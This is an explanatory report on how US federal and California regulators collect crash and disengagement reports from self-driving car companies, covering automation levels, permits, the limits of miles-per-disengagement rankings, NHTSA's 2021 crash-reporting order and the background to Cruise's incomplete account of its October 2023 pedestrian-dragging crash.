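# Crash and Disengagement Reporting for Self-Driving Cars in the United States, and the Cruise Case

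## Who regulates self-driving cars in the United States

Companies that run self-driving cars on American roads must report certain crashes to the government, mainly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, defects and recalls. Companies that operate in California also report to two state bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (the California DMV) issues permits to test and deploy self-driving vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues separate permits to carry passengers. California's reporting rules date from 2014 and the federal ones from 2021. For years California also collected reports of disengagements, which occur when, during testing, the driving system switches off or a human takes over because of a failure or for safety. Crash and disengagement reports are important because the federal government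 does not approve cars, self-driving or otherwise, before they go on the road.

### Levels of automation

A company's reporting duties depend first on how much of the driving its system does. Regulators use the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may warn of a hazard or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 feature, such as adaptive cruise control, handles either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 feature handles both at once, and the human driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 it does all the driving within a limited area and needs no human to step in.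 A Level 5 system would do all the driving on any road in any conditions, and nobody sells one.

The important distinction for regulators is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system is an advanced driver assistance system (Level 2 ADAS). Super Cruise, which General Motors offers in cars sold to the public, is a Level 2 system. It steers and controls speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. The usual example of a car driven by an ADS is the robotaxi, which carries passengers, usually for a fare. When San Francisco's transport agency wrote *Levels of Automation* (2023), Cruise, Waymo and Zoox were the three companies with robotaxis on the city's streets. The agency described all three as using an ADS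 and striving for Level 4.

The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the highway and at Level 0 a few minutes later. It depends on the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still responsible for watching it. On *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page for its federal reporting order (the General Order), NHTSA notes that companies listed a Level 2 system as an ADS in some reports and an ADS as a Level 2 system in others.

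Federal sources disagree about whether Level 3 vehicles are on sale in the United States. NHTSA tells consumers that every vehicle now on sale in the country needs the driver's full attention at all times, while the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes Level 3 as available in select passenger cars. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because the Level 3 system that the California DMV has accepted, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, works only on highways, in daylight and at no more than 40 miles per hour.

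### Federal powers: certification, defects and recalls

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act prohibits the sale of any vehicle that does not meet an applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. According to NHTSA, the act also requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply. *OVSC Mission*, NHTSA's 2013 account of its compliance office, describes this as a self-certification program in which the agency issues no approval stickers or labels. Each year, the office buys randomly selected vehicles from new-car dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them against the standards. An apparent failure leads to an investigation, which can end in a recall.

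This check is of little use for self-driving cars, because the standards cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and none sets a level of performance for an ADS. A vehicle that meets the existing standards can generally carry an ADS without NHTSA's approval, according to the agency's proposed rule *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Most Level 4 cars meet the standards by keeping the steering wheel and pedals of an ordinary car. A company that wants to leave those out may need an exemption. The main commercial exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA had granted only one petition for it by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Buying cars at random doesn't help much either, since manufacturers, developers and fleet operators own nearly all ADS vehicles and dealers have almost none to sell.

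NHTSA has not written a standard for the ADS itself. In its 2025 proposal, it said that the data, methods and metrics for one "do not yet exist". Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the safety of these cars. It may take a very large number of miles without a crash to show that a system is safer than human drivers, and a software update can change the system partway through the count. Instead of a standard, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, in which companies would submit to an independent assessment and regular reporting in return for a federal review. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2026, citing the comments it had received and its progress on other ADS work.

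Since 2017, NHTSA has invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. By July 2026, 35 companies had done so, and the public could read 26 of the documents. According to the law firm Covington, the documents tend to be high-level narrative descriptions of the product, and NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them.

NHTSA's main power therefore comes after something has gone wrong. It can look into a possible defect after a tip from a manufacturer, a consumer, a dealer or the police. It can request information from the company and obtain equipment to examine. A formal investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can require a recall, and the manufacturer must then notify owners and pay for the remedy. For an automated driving system, the remedy is often new software, which the company can sometimes send over the air without bringing the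 car in. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, also investigates crashes it selects, but its recommendations to NHTSA are not binding.

### State permits, and California's two regulators

In the United States, the states have long regulated drivers, while the federal government has regulated vehicles. States license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect cars and set the rules on insurance liability, but federal law limits their power to set vehicle safety standards. An automated driving system (ADS) does not fit this division well because it drives the vehicle and is also part of it. Even so, 43 states had enacted legislation on automated vehicles by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, with differing rules on permits and on whether a human must sit in the car as a backup.

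California passed an early law on testing in 2012 and became the center of the business. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, describes the rules that followed the law. In 2014 the DMV issued rules for testing with a safety driver, a trained person in the car who can take over from the ADS. In April 2018 it added rules for testing and deployment with nobody at the wheel. The DMV now issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The permit for testing with a driver has been fairly easy to get. Thirty-six companies held one in mid-2026, down from a peak of 58, while only six had received a permit for driverless testing.

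To run a self-driving taxi service, a company needs permission from the CPUC as well as a DMV permit. Under state law a firm that drives people for payment is a "charter-party carrier", and the CPUC licenses such carriers whether or not a human is driving. The company goes to the DMV first and then applies to the CPUC, as the commission explains in its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). The CPUC created two pilot programs in 2018 and two deployment programs in 2020. It gives the conditions for each in its guide, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, and in an announcement (CPUC 2022).

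| CPUC program | DMV permit required | Safety driver in the car | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |

The two approvals can come many months apart. On August 14, 2026, the CPUC allowed Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to extend its service to the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California as far as the Mexican border. The DMV had approved the same areas the year before, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

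State and federal regulators both acted after a crash in California in October 2021, when a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV took away the company's permit. NHTSA opened an investigation into the ADS, and the company recalled the three affected cars. Because of tiny rounding errors, the software could mistake a harmless discrepancy for an error in the car's location, and the ADS then shut itself off. The car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. Witnesses could not have identified the cause, which lay in the company's own code and records.

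### What regulators can see for themselves

After a driverless car crashes, the police have no driver to question, but the car's cameras, other sensors and software record what the system detected and did, and the company that operates the car receives all of that material. NHTSA notes on its page about the General Order that companies can generally report ADS crashes promptly and in great detail, because the cars record so much and can transmit it. Cars with Level 2 systems mostly belong to private owners, many record less, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts the company.

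The operator of a robotaxi knows more about a crash than anyone else, but it could also lose a permit over it. Outsiders get only partial information. Before 2021, NHTSA had limited sources of timely crash notices, and these varied by manufacturer. The California DMV had a similar problem with driverless cars that stalled in traffic. Companies did not have to report these stoppages until 2026, and the department knew of them only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly briefing.

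San Francisco tried to get better information from 911 calls. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority sent the CPUC a letter asking it to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially across the city. The letter used the calls to describe self-driving cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The authority's officials thought the calls probably captured only a fraction of the cases. Most of the calls came late at night, when few people were out to notice a stalled car, and many who did notice would not have thought to call 911.

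The agencies can still learn about a crash from police reports, witnesses and sometimes a bystander's video. The law also lets NHTSA request information from a manufacturer and lets the CPUC inspect a carrier's books, documents and correspondence. But if a company's first account of a crash leaves out an important part that nobody else saw, the regulator may have no reason to ask about it.

Cruise's conduct tested this system. The company, a San Francisco developer of self-driving cars, was founded in 2013 and bought by General Motors in 2016. In June 2022 it received the CPUC's first permit for a driverless robotaxi service with paying passengers. *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, the CPUC's public list, still shows three Cruise permits, all marked as suspended. On August 10, 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand to paid service around the clock in San Francisco. Within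 days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could at that time only suspend or revoke a permit, and it chose a milder agreement under which Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet. Then, on October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company left the dragging out of its account to regulators.

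The case raises the questions of what a company must report after a crash and what happens to it when the report is incomplete, both under the rules in force that night and under those agencies have written since.

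## California's first collision and disengagement reports, 2014 to 2020

California's first rules on testing self-driving cars took effect on September 16, 2014. They required every company with a testing permit to report each collision within 10 days and its disengagements once a year. The DMV kept both requirements, with changes, until it rewrote its rules in 2026. For both reports, the department relied on the company's own account of what its cars had done.

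### The collision report

Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reproduces the original rules in full. A company had to report whenever its car was "in any manner involved" in an accident that arose from the car's operation on a public road and caused property damage, injury or death. There was no minimum level of damage, and crashes that were another driver's fault counted too. The company reported on form OL 316, giving the names and addresses of the people involved, if it had them, and "a full description of how the accident occurred".

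The rule did not define a full description. It did not explicitly require the account to cover events after the impact, and it did not require corrections to an account that proved incomplete. When the DMV revised its rules in 2018, it renumbered the section and changed "accident" to "collision", but it kept the 10-day deadline and the requirement for a full description in the text that remained in force until 2026 (*Reporting Collisions*, California Code of Regulations).

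The California DMV posted the forms on its website. During the revision, members of the public asked it to also collect and publish video and technical data from each crash. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), the department refused because such data could reveal trade secrets, and added that it had modeled the form on the public accident reports that police use. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the company that fills in an OL 316 has a stake in the crash and a police officer does not.

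State law required self-driving cars to store their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies to keep it for three years. The DMV's draft rules for deployment would have extended the recording to at least 5 seconds after the collision, or until the car stopped if that took longer. Commenters objected that the law covered only the time before a collision, and the DMV deleted the extension. The state had therefore set no minimum for recording after a collision, which is when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian.

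### The disengagement report

The idea for the disengagement report came from NHTSA, which in May 2013 had encouraged states to collect data on how often test cars handed control back to their drivers. Under California's original definition, a disengagement occurred when the self-driving mode went off because of a detected technical failure, or when the test driver had to turn it off and start driving immediately for safety reasons. In 2018 the DMV added a third case for cars with nobody at the wheel, which covers any deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

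A company can usually settle the first part from its logs. The second depends on what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, which no one can observe, so the company has to decide it afterwards.

Each annual report covered December 1 to November 30 and was due on January 1. Under the 2014 rules, a company had to report the number of disengagements each month, the type of road, the circumstances (such as weather, construction or an accident), and whether it had planned the disengagement as a test. It also had to report each car's monthly miles in autonomous mode and how long the driver took to take control after an alert.

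In 2018, the DMV removed the takeover time and the question about planned tests from the reports. Companies had argued that they would run fewer planned tests if these added to a total that made them look bad. In return, companies had to state whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started each disengagement. The 2024 version of the rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, also required a standard form and a description of the cause that a non-technical person could follow.

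### Uber in San Francisco and Tempe

In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber claimed an exemption from the rules that imposed both reporting duties. The 2014 rules applied to cars that could drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring" and excluded driver assistance systems that could not. Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit, arguing that its cars were exempt because a person had to monitor them at all times. Nearly every car then being tested with a safety driver also needed constant monitoring, so under Uber's interpretation hardly any company would have had to report to the state. Within about a week the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. It obtained a California permit the next year. The DMV's 2018 rules defined a test vehicle as one that a human has to supervise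 continuously, which largely ruled out Uber's argument.

During that week one of the cars ran a red light. Uber blamed the human driver, but in February 2017 the *New York Times* reported, citing internal documents and two employees, that the car had been driving itself. Even with a permit, Uber would not have had to disclose the facts quickly. The car hit nothing, so no collision report would have been required, and if the driver never took over, there was no disengagement to report either.

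Arizona required no crash or disengagement reports from companies testing there. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves over the previous 18 months. In most of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. California would have published a form for each one on its roads that caused damage, but in Arizona the total became public only through the federal investigation of Herzberg's death.

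### Driverless cars and passenger services

California approved its rules for cars with nobody at the wheel in February, and they took effect two weeks after the Tempe crash. To test without a driver, a company had to certify that its cars could operate at Level 4 or 5 and had a communication link to a remote operator. It also had to tell local authorities in writing where, when and with how many cars it would test, and give police and fire services a plan for dealing with the cars. Several cities wanted the power to refuse consent, but the DMV replied that state law left the decision to the department.

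To get a deployment permit, a company certified, among other things, that its cars were designed to obey traffic law, and it submitted a summary of its testing, including miles driven and collisions. According to the California State Assembly briefing, companies owed the DMV collision and disengagement reports only for vehicles under a testing permit. The DMV still received crash data for deployed cars, but its rules did not require companies to send any until 2026. Automotive Testing Technology International reported that Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, objected at the time that the deployment rules did not require public reports of all crashes.

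The CPUC began collecting its own data in the same year. Its May 2018 decision on passenger pilots required each company to file a public report every quarter with these figures for each car:

- miles driven in passenger service, and how many of them were electric
- miles driven to reach each pickup
- time spent waiting between one trip and the next
- the number of passengers on each trip
- requests for wheelchair-accessible rides, and how many the company met or declined

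In a revised draft of the decision, the CPUC explained that it wanted to know how much people used the new service and whether people with disabilities could use it. None of the figures concerned crashes. The commission instead required companies to send it a copy of any collision report they sent the DMV, so both regulators began with the same company's account.

Companies opposed the quarterly reports, arguing that data from a small pilot would not be representative and that publishing it would help competitors. Leftlane News (2018), citing the *San Francisco Examiner*, reported that Lyft, Zoox and others had pressed the CPUC not to publish crash and driving data. Commissioner Liane Randolph refused, because the data would help the public judge the cars' safety. The CPUC also doubted that publication would help competitors, since every company carrying passengers in self-driving cars had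 to join the same program. It did reduce the reports from monthly to quarterly and exclude test driving without passengers. It rejected requests from San Francisco's transport agencies for the time and GPS location of every pickup and for data on traffic violations, leaving violations to the police.

Zoox was the only company to file for the first reporting period, which ended in January 2019, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. Waymo had reported 810,000 miles by late 2020, according to Tellus Venture Associates' *Waymo logs 800,000 miles in California autonomous ride sharing pilot*. When the CPUC allowed companies to charge fares in November 2020, it also asked for the time, date, census tract and occupancy of each trip, among other data. But companies could ask to redact the data, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog SF (2020), and Waymo and Cruise both later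 claimed confidentiality for parts of their reports.

### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Journalists and companies mostly used the annual reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. An invented example shows how misleading these rankings can be. Suppose companies A and B use the same self-driving system and each test it for 100,000 miles. Drivers must correct a system error once every 1,000 miles on city streets and once every 10,000 miles on freeways. They also take over out of caution, when the car would have been fine, twice as often as they take over for real errors.

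Company A does 90% of its testing on city streets and reports every takeover. Company B does 90% of its testing on freeways. Its engineers replay each takeover in simulation and report only those in which the car would have done something unsafe.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Freeway miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Necessary takeovers | 91 | 19 |
| Cautious takeovers | 182 | 38 |
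| Disengagements reported | 273 | 19 |
| Miles per disengagement | 366 | 5,263 |

Company B appears about 14 times better than Company A, although their software is identical. If B had counted disengagements as A did, it would have reported 57, or one every 1,754 miles. So B's choice of roads makes it look 4.8 times better, and its method of counting multiplies that by 3.

Readers of the real reports could not correct for either effect. Companies gave the road type for each disengagement but reported miles only as a monthly total for each car, so outsiders could not calculate separate rates for city streets and freeways.

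The DMV was unclear about which takeovers companies had to report. One commenter on the draft of the 2018 rules asked it to exclude takeovers made at the safety driver's discretion. The department answered that it wanted to hear about situations the system could not handle, such as construction zones, and that companies need not report a planned handover at the end of a test. It did not say whether they had to report takeovers made out of caution. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains why it dropped the reports, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the regulation was narrower. Waymo also read it narrowly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for every switch-off and notes that California's term meant only certain safety-relevant ones.

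### The published figures

The disengagement rates in companies' first reports, which covered the period to November 2015, differed by a factor of several hundred. According to Consumer Watchdog, the parts maker Bosch reported 625 disengagements in 935 miles, or one every 1.5 miles. Google, whose project later became Waymo, reported 341 in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars aren’t ready yet* (2016) noted that Tesla reported no disengagements and did not state its miles, so its miles per disengagement could not be calculated.

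IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* analyzed the reports for 2016, in which Waymo recorded 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. The vast majority of those miles were on surface streets in and around Mountain View, which Waymo described as a typical suburban environment. By 2018 Waymo had reached about 11,000 miles per disengagement, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) puts the best rate of any company in 2019 at 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles, and warns that the rate can fall simply because drivers come to trust the car.

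*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) covers four companies over the two years to November 2019. Waymo and Cruise each drove more than a million miles, with about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles. Pony.ai had about 0.2 and Zoox about 0.6. Cruise did much of its testing in San Francisco, so the similar rates may understate how well its system performed compared with Waymo's, but the reports don't contain enough information to check this.

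### What researchers learned from the reports

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, used the early California data to study how quickly drivers took over. The average was 0.83 seconds and was similar across companies, although it varied with the kind of road and the kind of disengagement. The regulation counted the time from when the car alerted its driver, so the data don't show how drivers respond to an error that the system itself has missed. In the Tempe crash, the driver had been looking down, and the system gave no alert until a fraction of a second before the impact. A driver who misses an error altogether produces no disengagement, so an inattentive driver can improve a company's disengagement rate.

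The same researchers found that the number of accidents closely followed the number of autonomous miles. Accidents are much less closely linked to disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier work, including a study that found an average of one accident per 178 disengagements. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* describes a larger study by Boggs and colleagues, which covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or about one crash per 1,300 disengagements. The two studies may not have matched crashes to disengagements in the same way, but the sevenfold gap suggests that nobody can reliably estimate one count from the other.

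*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which still ranks the California data among the most reliable public long-term sources, treats Waymo's rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. That assumes one accident for every 12 to 50 disengagements, a far higher rate than either study found.

The written descriptions were potentially more useful than the rates because they could show which situations the cars could not handle. But the DMV set no categories of cause, so each research team invented its own, as the review of studies in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) shows. An analysis of the 2017 to 2021 reports, summarized in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found the entries repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct what had happened. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) had to process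 the companies' files by hand before they could do any statistics for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*.

### The companies' objections and the DMV's reply

Waymo (2017) cited its disengagement report as a sign of progress, but three years later the company announced on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, called the report "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". Claims Journal (2020) reported both statements and noted that Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen 134% in 2019, so poor results that year do not explain Vogt's criticism.

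According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt said that some takeovers at Cruise were precautions or courtesies to other drivers. Part of his argument was that a company anxious about its disengagement figure would test and give demonstrations on easier roads. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving developer Aurora, had made a related point in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (2018), writing that miles on uncongested freeways are easy to accumulate but teach a company less than miles in a city.

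The incentive problem is most worrying when it affects the safety driver. Safe Autonomy (2020), a blog on the safety of self-driving cars, describes a hypothetical test car that is about to run a red light late at night. The driver knows that the company wants few disengagements, sees no cross traffic and lets the car go through. This unsafe decision improves the company's figure.

The DMV had heard many of these complaints when it revised its rules. Companies told it in 2017 that the reports were burdensome and had led to misleading news coverage, and one commenter proposed that companies report things their cars had done well. The department kept the reports, replying that they added to the data available for research, showed the public what the technology could and could not do, and let the DMV check whether companies were fixing the causes of disengagements that affected safety. It also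 turned down requests for quarterly reports, saying that annual reports balanced the work for companies against the value of the information.

These reasons largely hold despite the case against miles per disengagement, because none of them requires comparing companies. According to GM Authority (2020), Vogt thought the data gave the public a good sense of what was happening on the roads but objected to using it to rank companies. However, the DMV's reasons depend on the written descriptions, which the companies wrote themselves, often in too little detail for a reader to tell what had gone wrong.

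## The federal crash-reporting order, 2021 to 2023

On June 29, 2021, NHTSA ordered carmakers, technology companies and fleet operators to report crashes that involved an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. California had already been collecting collision reports on self-driving test cars for almost seven years. The federal order applied nationwide, set much shorter deadlines and also covered the Level 2 cars that ordinary drivers own. By October 2023, NHTSA had amended the order twice, and its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) governed what Cruise had to report.

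### Why the older reports were not enough

Manufacturers already sent NHTSA some crash information under its early-warning rules. NHTSA listed the gaps in those rules in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), its justification to the White House budget office for the new order. Manufacturers filed early-warning reports only once a quarter. They had to report a death only if someone outside the company had made a claim or alleged a defect, and low-volume manufacturers did not have to report injuries. The reports did not identify cars with an ADS or a Level 2 system. A company that operated self-driving cars without manufacturing anything did not have to report under these rules.

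If a driverless car injured a pedestrian in January and the pedestrian filed a claim in May, the manufacturer might include the injury in its second-quarter report, which would not show that the car had been driving itself. By then, the developer could have updated the software several times. NHTSA can send a special investigation team to inspect the scene and the vehicle after a serious crash, but it has to learn of the crash within days for the inspection to be useful.

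NHTSA also acted in 2021 because crashes involving these systems had already killed several people, and it expected the number to grow as companies put more of the vehicles on the road. Steven Cliff, then the agency's acting head, said the data would "quickly help identify safety issues", according to Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies*. He also hoped that collecting it would persuade the public that the government was watching closely. Safety advocates welcomed the order, and the Center for Auto Safety (2021), a consumer group, called it a "fundamental and necessary step" in a letter to Cliff that July.

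### An order instead of a regulation

NHTSA issued the order under 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), a provision of the vehicle safety act that lets it "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA classes both ADS and Level 2 systems as motor vehicle equipment, so it could name software developers and parts suppliers as well as carmakers. It served the first order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The service list attached to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) includes Ford, Toyota and Waymo, along with Apple, Verizon, a Virginia electric utility and a bus agency in Livermore, California. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, are listed separately, and each had its own duty to report.

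The order bound only the companies on the list. Owners of Level 2 cars did not have to report anything, and neither did a new developer until NHTSA served it with the order. NHTSA expected to add about seven companies a year, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2021), a notice inviting comments on the order.

Agencies normally publish a draft regulation and take comments before the rule binds anyone, but NHTSA did not do this for the order. It served the order on June 29, and the next day the budget office gave the agency emergency approval to collect the reports for six months. Companies had to start reporting ten days after they were served. NHTSA invited comments only on September 30, when it needed a three-year approval. By the November comment deadline, companies had been filing for more than four months.

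Issuing an order was faster than writing a regulation, but companies had to work out the details as they went. A week after the order came out, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), a trade group whose members make about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the country, sent NHTSA 37 questions. In November it wrote that many issues were still open. An order is also easier to change than a regulation, and NHTSA rewrote this one again in 2025. Each version had an end date. The original was to run for three years, and the second amendment restarted that period in April 2023.

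### Which crashes a company had to report

The order as it stood in October 2023 defined a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage, injury or death. As in California, there was no minimum amount of damage. A company's car also counted as involved if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the impact without touching anything, for example by braking for no reason so that the driver behind swerved into a parked van.

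The system also had to be on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A company therefore could not leave out a crash because the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, just before the impact. The reports also include some crashes in which the human had been driving for up to 30 seconds beforehand, long enough to cover more than half a mile at 65 miles per hour. The order's second amendment widened the condition to cover attempts to switch the system on, even if the car rejected them.

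The deadlines ran from notice, the moment a company received information about a crash from any source, including a customer's phone call, a lawsuit, a news report or the car's own data, even if the company had not verified it. Notice applied to the consequences of a crash as well as to the crash itself. If a carmaker heard on Monday that one of its Level 2 cars had been in a minor collision, it did not have to report it. If it heard on Thursday that an ambulance had taken someone to the hospital, it had to report the crash by Friday.

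### The deadlines

The order set the deadline by how serious the crash was. The most urgent reports covered crashes that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. The last term means anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. These were the reports due in October 2023:

| Report | What it covered | Systems | Due |
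|---|---|---|---|
| One-day | A death, a trip to the hospital for treatment, or a vulnerable road user | ADS and Level 2 | 1 calendar day after notice |
| Ten-day | An update to every one-day report | ADS and Level 2 | 10th calendar day after notice |
| Five-day | An air bag deployment or a towed vehicle, with none of the above | ADS and Level 2 | 5 calendar days after notice |
| Monthly | Any other crash | ADS only | 15th of the next month |
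| Monthly update | Important new or different information about a crash already reported | ADS and Level 2 | 15th of the next month |
| No new information | A statement that there was nothing to add that month | All companies on the list | 15th of the next month |

The company had to meet the one-day and five-day deadlines even on weekends and holidays. An air bag deployment, a tow or an injury counted even if it involved another vehicle or someone outside the company's car. The test for vulnerable road users covered, for example, a cyclist struck by any vehicle in the crash, or an unhurt cyclist accused of making two cars collide.

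Companies filed the one-day and ten-day reports on the same form. NHTSA expected a company to know little the day after a crash, so it wanted a prompt first notice to decide whether to send investigators, and a fuller account nine days later.

### The narrative, and what a company could leave out

Most of the disputes about Cruise's reports concern the form's free-text field, called the narrative. In *Consent Order Cruise Crash Reporting*, its 2024 announcement of a settlement with the company, NHTSA wrote that crash reports "must include pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". California's rule did not explicitly cover events after the impact. The federal wording required Cruise to describe the pullover maneuver, in which the car moved to the side of the road with the pedestrian underneath it, whether the maneuver was considered part of the crash or something that came after it.

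It is useful to ask what happened after the impact, because a report that ended there would not show defects in how an ADS responds to a crash. A human driver who hits someone usually knows it, stops and looks. An ADS has to detect that it has hit something, work out what, and choose between staying put and clearing the road. A defect in that part of the software can injure a person whom the first impact did not.

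Even with the short deadline, a company had to report what it knew. If it lacked some of the information when a report was due, the order required it to give "as much information as you have available at the time", explain why the rest was missing and file an update later. Every update had to be complete in itself, without referring back to an earlier report. A company that found an error had to contact NHTSA as soon as possible and identify the correction in its next report on the crash.

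These rules worked well for facts that a company learned late. They worked less well for facts it knew from the start and left out, because the duty to file monthly updates depended on receiving new information. To prevent such omissions, the order relied on the duty to answer fully the first time, and on penalties. A company that failed to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" faced a civil penalty of up to $26,315 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $131.6 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA could also refer the matter to the Justice Department, which could go to court to compel an answer. A single incomplete report left uncorrected for 30 days could in principle cost a company up to $789,450. That is a modest sum for a company of Cruise's size, and reaching the maximum would take many violations or many years.

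NHTSA published most of what companies reported. It let them claim confidentiality for three items:

- the hardware and software versions of the system
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers meant the system to work
- the narrative

The narrative is the part of a report that is most informative to outsiders, but companies could ask to withhold it. To do so, a company put brackets around the words it wanted hidden and sent NHTSA a separate letter justifying its claim of confidentiality. The public version showed a redaction notice in place of the bracketed words. NHTSA still received the full text and could reject the claim, and it asked companies to keep such claims narrow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation expected companies to request confidentiality for most of their reports.

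### The industry's objections in 2021

NHTSA received 14 comments in the fall of 2021. Safety and consumer groups mostly supported the order, while industry mostly criticized it. The agency replied in the December 2021 version of its justification, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. By then it had five months of reports.

The companies first complained about the workload. NHTSA had assumed that one person could prepare a report in a couple of hours. The Alliance replied that several people, including lawyers, had to review each report almost simultaneously to meet the one-day deadline. NHTSA thought the companies' figures might be at the high end, but it had no better data and adopted most of them.

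| Task | NHTSA, September 2021 | Alliance, November 2021 | NHTSA, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day report | 2 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Ten-day update | 1 hour | 20 hours | 20 hours for Level 2, 14 for ADS |
| Monthly check by a Level 2 manufacturer | 2 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours of screening, plus 15 minutes to file |

The estimated reporting burden rose from 11,745 to 31,319 hours a year, which NHTSA valued at about $3.3 million. That is roughly $30,000 for each company on the list, although the burden was very uneven. Five-day reports on Level 2 crashes made up 59% of the hours, and NHTSA expected about 20 manufacturers to file them. It estimated that in a typical month 80% of companies would only have to file the statement that they had nothing new. Given these numbers, the objection about cost is weak, even if one accepts the industry's own estimates.

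The Alliance's stronger complaint was that one day was too short to check a report, so companies would send NHTSA inaccurate information and then have to retract it. NHTSA had set a precedent for a longer deadline with Takata's defective air-bag inflators. In 2015, it ordered companies to report ruptures within one day, but after manufacturers objected, it extended the deadline to five days. The Alliance wanted a single five-day report to replace both the one-day and ten-day reports.

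NHTSA accepted part of this. It said its first months of reports had shown that prompt notice was most valuable for the crashes it was most likely to investigate on site, and that evidence could disappear if it waited. So it sensibly decided to keep the one-day and ten-day reports for deaths, hospital trips and vulnerable road users, and to create the five-day report for air bag deployments and towed cars. The agency estimated that 92% of the urgent Level 2 reports and 80% of the urgent ADS reports would move to the longer deadline.

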